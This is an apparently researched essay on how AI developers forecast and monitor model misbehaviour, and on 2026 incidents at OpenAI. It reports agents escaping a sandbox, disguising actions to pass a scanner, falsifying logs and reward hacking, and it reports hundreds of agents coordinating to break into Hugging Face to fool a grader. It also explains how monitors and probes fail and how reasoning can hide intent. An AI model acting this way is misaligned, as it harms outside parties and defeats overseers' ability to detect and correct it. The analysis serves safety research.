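A test is a poor guide to real behaviour if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. Across six groups of conventional tests, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones.

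Conventional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out what the model could do or asking for help with school assignments.

The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They found such statements in 26.8 per cent of responses in tests for scheming, 0.018 per cent in real use and 0.007 per cent in the replay. Metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model is being overseen, followed a similar pattern.

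One comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests why the rate was lower in the replay than in real use. Models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and this may have happened less often in the replay.

These results are good evidence that real conversations remove most of the obvious clues that a model is being tested. However, they come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. In a test before release, an older model wrote the earlier responses in each conversation, and a capable model might notice the change of style. The search for statements about testing also detects only suspicions that the model writes down.

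### Similar users instead of similar models

OpenAI's original argument for iterative deployment assumed that each model is a good guide to the next. The replay relies on a weaker assumption, that people will use the new model in similar ways to the old one. Because the new model writes the responses, its faults don't have to resemble the old model's, and a developer can still run the test after completely changing its training methods.

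Replaying real conversations strengthens the case for learning from release. Conversations with the previous model provide realistic tests for the next one, so the developer can expose and detect some errors without putting more users at risk. Replay does not help trace the cause of an error, and people still have to use the first model before there are any conversations to replay.

Usage does vary over time. In the median category, the rate of a fault changed more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the system prompt rather than changes in what people asked. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

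A new model can also change what people do with it. If it is much better at planning, more users may ask it to manage their finances, and last month's conversations will contain few such requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do.

The replay also has difficulty with slow harms because it tests one response at a time. The old model has already shaped the conversation, so the test cannot show where the new model would have led it. This might help explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low. But the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, and they attribute most of their largest errors to the artificial environment, so there may be another explanation.

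The method also depends on its graders. For the deception categories, the graders read the model's chain of thought, and some faults are hard to define without it. If future models reason less openly, the forecasts and the checks after release could match and still both be too low.

### What outside auditors can do

Only the developer can see its users' recent conversations. Outsiders could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to the release of their chats and got free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of fault rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9 per cent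 of the time.

Calculator hacking was one of the successes of the WildChat replay. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 did it at a similar rate in the replay and in real use, although people had written the WildChat messages to much older models. An outside auditor with access to GPT-5.1 and its tool calls could therefore have found the fault without OpenAI's private data.

Individual forecasts from WildChat can still be far off. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, which also included two earlier models, 95 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a true rate of 1 or 100. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of fault most closely connected to agents and tools, including calculator hacking. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

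Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. For the deception categories, hiding it from the graders increased the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one fault, presenting uncertain information as certain, which is hard to detect without knowing how uncertain the model was.

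They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that appeared in both comparisons, the ranking was almost identical to one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Ordinary chats might therefore reveal a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may instead mostly reflect common faults such as overconfidence. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but both judges could share the same bias.

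Outsiders know how well WildChat predicts the behaviour of OpenAI's models only because OpenAI compared it with private data. Other developers would have to publish similar comparisons before anyone could say whether it works as well for their models.

### Failures too rare to appear

A replay can only find failures that occur in the conversations it samples. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of 1 million is

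1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent

About nine times in ten, the developer would miss a failure that occurs once per 10 million responses. To have a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once, the developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations, and the audit would then have to detect a single bad response among them. At the hypothetical service with 100 million responses a day, the same failure would still occur about ten times a day.

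OpenAI did not expect its experiments to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At the same hypothetical service, a fault just below that limit would occur almost 500 times a day. If the fault were padding or a false claim about a search, a developer could reasonably wait for complaints after release. But 500 daily cases of advice that could kill someone, or of actions that destroy data, would be a disaster, and the replay would not have reliably detected the fault beforehand.

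Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. Suppose a failure happens only in conversations about medication, which make up one conversation in 1,000. If it occurs in one in 10,000 of those, replaying 30,000 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The developer can then divide the rate by 1,000 to estimate its overall frequency. This method requires a good guess about which conversations are risky, much like choosing prompts for a conventional test. It also requires old conversations in which the failure could occur. If a new model has a tool that its predecessor lacked, replaying old conversations is unlikely to show how the model will misuse it.

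## Monitors for live traffic, and the accidental grading of model reasoning

A fault too rare to appear in a replay of old conversations can still occur many times a day after release. People can read only a tiny fraction of the millions of responses, so automated monitors do most of the reading. Some search conversations with users, some follow the reasoning and actions of agents, and experimental ones examine activity inside the network. When a fault is rare, most of the monitors' alarms are false. The monitors that read reasoning also depend on models continuing to write down what they are doing, and in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a training error that could have discouraged its models from doing so.

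### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to search ChatGPT conversations for problems without knowing in advance what to look for. A reasoning model first finds conversations in which the user becomes more upset or discouraged. It then judges whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quotes its evidence. AI models then group the diagnoses into common themes. OpenAI ran this search on past conversations from users whose settings allow such use.

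Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either single cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or making a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. A judge given only the code might well have passed it. In another, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. No single reply was bad enough to notice, so a reward model that scores one response at a time would probably have missed the pattern.

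However, this method finds only some of the violations. Sheahan doesn't say how often users' moods worsen, but suppose it happens in one conversation in ten. If those conversations are twice as likely to contain a violation, they contain 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18 per cent, of all violations. The other 82 per cent occur in conversations where the user's mood doesn't worsen. Those conversations would include that of the pharmacist in Williams and colleagues' simulation, who approved of the advice to sell her stock, and those of many people who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery.

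OpenAI found one of its examples by luck. A user wanted help rewriting increasingly intense pleas for money, which the judge flagged as a possible romance scam. The search turned up the conversation only because the pleas sounded distressed, and it would probably have missed the scam if the messages had been cheerful.

Sheahan stresses that OpenAI uses users' mood to choose which conversations to examine, not as a training target. This matters because a model trained to prevent bad moods could learn to placate people, and OpenAI would then find fewer problems even if just as many existed.

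More capable judges did better. On a test set that combined real conversations with deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5 found more of the problems with fewer false alarms than the older model o3, and o3 did better than o1. GPT-5's ratings of how serious each problem was also came closest to those of human experts. Sheahan concludes that detection will improve as models become more capable. The results are evidence against the worry that correction must weaken with capability, but they don't settle the question, because GPT-5 judged only responses from GPT-4o and itself, not from a stronger model.

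### Reading an agent's reasoning and actions

A user's mood is less informative when an agent works alone. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands before the user sees a short report, and the user may be pleased with a report that is false. Developers therefore have another language model read the record of the agent's work.

OpenAI described such a system for its own staff's coding agents in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each agent's tool use and reasoning after the session ends, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sends suspicious cases to people for review. Because it runs after the session, the monitor can reveal a bad action and help prevent the next one, but it cannot stop the first. By September, OpenAI had extended misalignment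 monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which requires significant computing power according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

An agent's actions are sometimes enough to reveal a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor would flag many highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning. Reasoning matters more when misconduct looks the same as an honest mistake. For example, if a model does badly on a safety test, its answers alone can't show whether it lacked the ability or was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

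Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, measured how much a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. They collected programming and system administration tasks with automatic checks that an agent could fool, and told three frontier models to look for ways to pass without doing the task as intended. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each run looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest runs, it caught 82 per cent of the cheating when it saw the full reasoning and actions, 62 per cent after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove open mentions of cheating, and 44 per cent when it saw only the actions and their results.

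The 82 per cent may be an overestimate, because an agent told to cheat will probably discuss cheating more openly than one that learned to cheat in training. The 62 per cent may be a better estimate for a model that describes what it is doing without calling it a shortcut.

### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes while generating text. Since it doesn't rely on the text itself, it could in principle detect a shortcut that the model never mentions. It needs access to those internal numbers, which outside auditors rarely have. It also needs labelled examples, so it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has labelled.

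In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a probe to tell the two apart. They also tested the probe on copies trained on mixtures containing 5 to 90 per cent reward hacking examples. For the copies trained on any reward hacking examples, the probe's F1 score, measured against GPT-4o's labels for the answers, was between 0.76 and 0.96. A score of 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms.

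The signal was strongest early in the reasoning of Meta's Llama but late in that of Alibaba's Qwen, so a developer who changes models may have to rebuild the probe rather than just recalibrate it.

*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy on a narrower problem. The study covers 173,561 attempts by the small model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems, some of which let it edit the tests as well as the solution. The best monitor combined probes with simple features of the finished files. It scored a cheating attempt higher than an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7 per cent of the time on average, and added only 8 milliseconds of delay. The task partly explains this success, because where the model could edit the tests, 98 per cent of the cheating involved changing them, which an ordinary file comparison can reveal.

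When Jiang and colleagues trained monitors to recognise only successful cheating, the monitors were bad at recognising attempts in general. On problems with editable tests, they ranked attempts above honest work only 13 to 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Monitors trained on all attempts did so at least 96 per cent of the time. A developer who builds a monitor from past incidents could have the same problem, since failed attempts seldom become incidents.

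Agents' real tasks are also much longer than these exercises. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, examined 103 runs by Qwen3.5-27B, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. The runs averaged about 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and lasted up to 120 turns. Shortly before the model cheated, the probe's signal became erratic and seemed to jump briefly instead of rising steadily. A monitor that averages the signal over a whole run might miss those jumps. The team mainly used the probe to change the model's behaviour, and left its value as a monitor to later research.

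A developer can also use an accurate probe in training. Jiang and colleagues did this by penalising the model when their monitor detected cheating. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent, and the monitor remained accurate. But Meek and colleagues advise against training on safety monitors, because earlier research found that capable models can learn to disguise their internal activity. Jiang and colleagues used a small model that writes short programs, which is not a demanding test of that risk. A developer who trains on a probe needs a separate monitor, kept out of training, to check independently whether the cheating has stopped.

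### Why most alarms are false

When a fault is rare, most alarms are false, as with counting users in distress. Suppose a developer applies the *Terminal Wrench* monitor to 100,000 responses, of which 35 have a fault, the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 99,965 responses, or about 4,998 false alarms.

| What the monitor reads | Share of cheating caught | Real faults caught, out of 35 | Share of flags that are real |
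|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | 82% | 29 | 0.57% |
| Reasoning without open mentions of cheating, and actions | 62% | 22 | 0.43% |
| Actions only | 44% | 15 | 0.31% |

Even with the full reasoning, fewer than 1 in 100 of the monitor's flags on live traffic are correct. In the experiment, about 96 per cent were correct at the same threshold, because Bercovich and colleagues tested the monitor on 3,632 cheating runs and only 2,352 honest ones. The monitor is equally good in both cases, but a much larger share of live traffic is honest, so a higher proportion of its flags are false.

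Developers can raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more real faults, or add a second stage of review. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads the 5,027 flagged responses and keeps 90 per cent of the real faults and 1 per cent of the false alarms. About 26 real faults and 50 false alarms remain, so roughly a third of the remaining flags are real. The second model reads only 5 per cent of the traffic, and people check 76 responses instead of 5,027. Sheahan's method is similar, with worsening mood as the first stage, and OpenAI's monitor for coding agents passes its flags to human reviewers.

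The second stage cannot recover faults that the first stage missed, which in this example are 6 of the 35 if the first monitor reads the reasoning and about 20 if it reads only actions. The calculation also assumes that the second model rarely makes the same errors as the first. If both misclassify authorised deletions as sabotage, for instance, the second model might keep 20 per cent of the false alarms. That would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2.5 per cent of the remaining flags would point to real faults.

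Volume is another problem. At the hypothetical service with 100 million responses a day, a rate of 76 in every 100,000 would give people 76,000 responses to check each day. Checking a sample would be enough to discover a common type of fault and estimate its rate, but not to stop each case before it did damage.

OpenAI's monitor rates the severity of a model's behaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that only false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor had ever triggered level 4. Reviewers who have seen only false alarms at that level could easily dismiss the first real alert.

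### When reward signals could see the reasoning

Much of this monitoring depends on models writing openly about what they are doing. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them and keep misbehaving. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

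In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had partly failed to keep its models' reasoning hidden from the AI graders whose scores feed into the reward. The graders had been able to see the reasoning during some reinforcement learning for recent models. OpenAI shared a draft of its account with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, which published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

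The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty graders scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts. OpenAI found the error by scanning earlier runs with a system it had built to automatically detect when training exposes the chain of thought to a grader. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research reports that training had exposed the reasoning in 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

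This can do damage when, for example, a model produces the same faulty code in two attempts at a programming task, but its reasoning in only one of them mentions that the code works only for the cases in the test. A grader that sees only the code gives both attempts the same score, but one that also sees the reasoning may give the candid attempt a lower score, and training then makes such admissions less likely. The model may stop taking the shortcut, or it may continue without mentioning it, in which case a monitor that reads the next model's reasoning loses its best evidence.

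Accidentally grading a model's reasoning can therefore hide other reward errors. It could also distort checks that rely on that reasoning, such as the deception graders in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

Learning from release helped little here, because ChatGPT users usually don't see the model's full reasoning and so can't report that a sentence is missing from it. OpenAI found the fault by inspecting its training setup, so it learned of the problem and its cause at the same time. Verification remained difficult, because OpenAI had to judge whether the reasoning was still trustworthy partly by reading that reasoning.

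### What the evidence on harm can rule out

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what it reads. It argued that seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

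The score comes from a set of tests. In one kind, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* calls an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the model's situation and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. For example, they might add a hint to an exam question and check whether the reasoning shows that the model used it. The measure, g-mean², multiplies the share of such cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that caught 80 per cent and cleared 90 per cent would score 0.72. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the tests in April, so outsiders can apply them to other models.

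OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately let training affect the reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had received. The properties of the reasoning that the researchers measured, such as how confident it sounded, did not change substantially.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. It still had doubts about small effects in the data that would have serious consequences. Suppose a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader marked it down only in those. The model might learn to stop mentioning this, while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same.

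The comparison of graders isn't precise enough to exclude this. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with those that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. Redwood Research notes that those two could plausibly disagree 3 per cent of the time, which would hide an effect of 1 per cent. An effect that small could still matter because frontier training runs are so large. Redwood guesses that the whole run involved 10 trillion tokens, in which case 1 per cent of 1.5 per cent of it would be 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks that may be more training than in almost any published research on how quickly such pressure damages reasoning. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

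Redwood estimated that there was perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the models had learned to leave out worrying statements of this kind. Even if they had, it expected that their reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to do something damaging. But developers would lose the early evidence of a bad tendency that they need to correct the training before anything happens.

How reassuring this evidence is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company updated its post to answer Redwood Research's most important questions, but it did not share the evidence for some of its claims. Redwood calls the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects selective reporting. For a reader who doesn't, there is good evidence that the mistake did not do large, general damage to these models' reasoning. That evidence is much less informative about rare admissions, which may be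 the most valuable ones.

Fixing the graders may not end the problem either. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text that older ones wrote, which is also how goblins could have reached GPT-5.5. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could partly inherit obscured reasoning this way. One comment on the review of OpenAI's post suggests that training on examples of reasoning might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the examples were honest. Training on answers alone can also change the reasoning. Redwood Research thinks these indirect effects could well matter more than the 1.5 per cent, and that outside critics should not focus too much on accidental grading.

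### GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning

Reasoning became less useful to monitors within months. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that cannot easily shape its reasoning on request will also struggle to keep evidence out of that reasoning. In September the system card for GPT-6 Astra reported much greater control. According to Forkast, the model scored 60.9 per cent for controlling its reasoning, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

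OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals about its misbehaviour. In one test, telling the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, and it sometimes escaped monitors that read nothing else. It also seemed able to do badly on a test without being caught when researchers told it to. It could complete many more tasks with no written reasoning at all, which leaves a monitor with only the actions. OpenAI's monitors for live traffic read both reasoning and actions, but The Stack quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower" monitorability for most output lengths even with this kind of monitor.

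OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide useful reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need long reasoning should still leave evidence. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. They show that the model can evade monitoring, but provide little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

Accidental grading does not seem to be the cause. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure on the reasoning was involved, and doubts that changes to the network's design explain the difference. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and this change accompanied its greater ability to work without reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, listed several possible causes, including rewards for shorter reasoning, indirect pressure from other stages of training,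 and larger models relying less on reasoning. A developer could therefore fix every faulty grader and still lose the evidence its monitors use.

OpenAI released Astra because its tests showed that the model behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But the monitor that raised these flags judged the models by their chain of thought. If it caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious actions but only 40 per cent of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear.

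Those percentages are invented, and the real gap is probably smaller, since serious actions can often be recognised without seeing the model's reasoning. Other tests also support OpenAI's conclusion. In simulated workplaces, where the tests measured what happened rather than what the model wrote, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for Sol. Astra therefore seems to behave better, but the flags alone are a poor measure of how much better.

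Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". OpenAI expects that a few more declines like this one would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking for ways to reverse the decline and for alternatives, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity. Wilhelm, Jiang, Meek and their colleagues tested their probes on models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, but did not test them on a frontier model that was trying to avoid detection.

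## Long-running agents at OpenAI in 2026: paused access and actions that could not be undone

Monitoring cannot undo the actions it reveals. This became more important in 2026, when OpenAI began using models that could work alone for hours or days. In one case, staff noticed misbehaviour during a small internal trial, and OpenAI paused access to the model and strengthened its safeguards. In another, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face before OpenAI realised what they were doing. The model behind most of that attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

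### A trial inside the company

In a post on 20 July 2026, OpenAI described problems with the internal model that had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. When a restriction blocked earlier models, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

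One test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and then published its result.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and it tried to obtain them. When an automated scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner. It did not hide this from the user or in its reasoning.

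OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed such behaviour, and many of its safety controls judged one action at a time. Such controls can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also gave users a clearer view of long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. OpenAI tested the new monitoring by putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious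 circumvention of the safeguards.

The evidence that the repair worked is the weakest part of this account. OpenAI tested the repair on a few known failures and gave no figures. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out, but the same command might do damage next time.

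### Finding the problem or patching each case

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. By that standard, the trial succeeded, because OpenAI staff, the only people with access, found the problem and the company acted on it before giving the model to more people. This supports OpenAI's 2025 argument for learning from release, although the trial was much smaller than a public launch.

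Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for its candour and for pausing the model, but objects to it restoring access. He thinks iterative deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem. If they use it to "patch the marginal issue over and over", he writes, they are sitting on a time bomb.

Mowshowitz thinks the underlying problem is that the model puts finishing its task ahead of its instructions and what the user obviously wants. He doubts that it simply forgot it was supposed to stay in its sandbox. Training it to remember instructions may have helped somewhat, and monitoring will catch many attempts, but he thinks the model will still be inclined to try.

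Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and monitors stop 99 per cent of the attempts. In 100,000 tasks, the agent makes 100 attempts and one succeeds. In a million tasks, ten succeed, and more will if the next model is better at avoiding the monitors. Making the agent ten times less likely to try would bring the number back to one with the same monitoring.

OpenAI says its memory training kept the model aligned through longer tasks. If so, OpenAI fixed the model itself as well as the safeguards around it. But without figures for how often the model attempted forbidden actions before and after the changes, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than better monitoring.

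Mowshowitz suggests that if escapes are frequent, it might be right to treat the training run as a failure and start again, because further correction could teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. He admits that this currently seems an unreasonably strict standard. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, sees the pause as a good sign for safety, since the company took down a well-loved system even though this hurt its own research.

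Mowshowitz also points out that the known escapes were easy to notice because the model mostly left the sandbox to report finished work. If it had left for another reason, OpenAI might not have found out. The day after publishing its post, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, without its usual safeguards against hacking, to measure the models' full abilities.

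Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score and found that they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied them with software. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

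OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research.

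The agents found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet and used them, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to gain wider access. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process the company's datasets, obtained more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes most of this to an internal research model it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public one also took part.

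METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read a record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they did not simply submit the flags.

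As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check the agents feared. If so, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and they attacked an outside company because of a mistaken belief about a grader.

OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions online more than METR does. Both motives probably played some part, since agents searched Hugging Face for material related to their tasks. METR had good evidence for its account, including about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, but it relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse those records. The difference matters for the repair because keeping solutions off the internet would prevent agents from stealing them but would not stop agents from trying to deceive a scorer.

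The two accounts also differ on how far the agents could tamper with the evidence. METR estimates that agents falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, although only on a small scale. OpenAI says that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two may be describing different sets of logs, but the question matters because developers need trustworthy records to trace a fault.

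### Warnings before the attack

The attack followed about two months of warnings. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the software service asking other agents for a missing file, and others soon began using the service as a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents' heavy use of the service made it crash on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes the agents had used and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

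Three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, which would have made the repair look successful. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached the internet by another route. By that evening, agents had built a new message board, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

This is strong evidence for Mowshowitz's objection to patching. OpenAI had correctly identified and fixed particular weaknesses, but the agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for workarounds. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

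Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its test environment. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. When OpenAI reported the credentials to Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the episode.

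OpenAI took even longer to discover that an agent had accessed Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent gained access in June 2026, and OpenAI discovered this in August and disclosed it in September. The Hugging Face attack came to light within days partly because it was large and the victim noticed. A developer may have no reason to look for a smaller intrusion and may discover it only when searching old records.

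### What the training rewards explain

OpenAI has established that training rewarded some behaviour similar to what the agents did in July. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to set a specific time on a social media post, but the interface did not allow this. The agent gained control of the machine, changed the time directly and was rewarded.

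Tasks like the second are especially dangerous because honest work cannot succeed. Suppose 1,000 attempts at a solvable task produce 400 honest successes and 10 successful cheats. Cheating accounts for about 2 per cent of the rewarded attempts. If the task is impossible and 10 attempts still succeed by cheating, every rewarded attempt is a cheat, and training can only make cheating more likely.

OpenAI searched the agents' reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the incident. In one run behind the main research model, agents also probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents hardly changed in that run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply.

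The link between these rewards and the July attack is an inference. OpenAI says that rewarding improvised communication "likely" made a message board a more obvious idea during the tests. It believes the habit began when training with an official collaboration tool carried over to situations without one. Both explanations are plausible, but a rising rate during training does not prove that a particular reward caused it, because the models were also becoming more capable and so better at finding unintended routes.

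In the goblin case, OpenAI compared how a particular reward signal scored responses with and without the fault. Its incident report on the agents describes rewarded examples and rising trends, but doesn't compare models trained with and without those rewards. Such a comparison would show how much of the behaviour would remain if no known cheat had been rewarded. Other conditions also contributed, including the impossible tasks, the long time the agents were given to work on them and the messages they received from one another.

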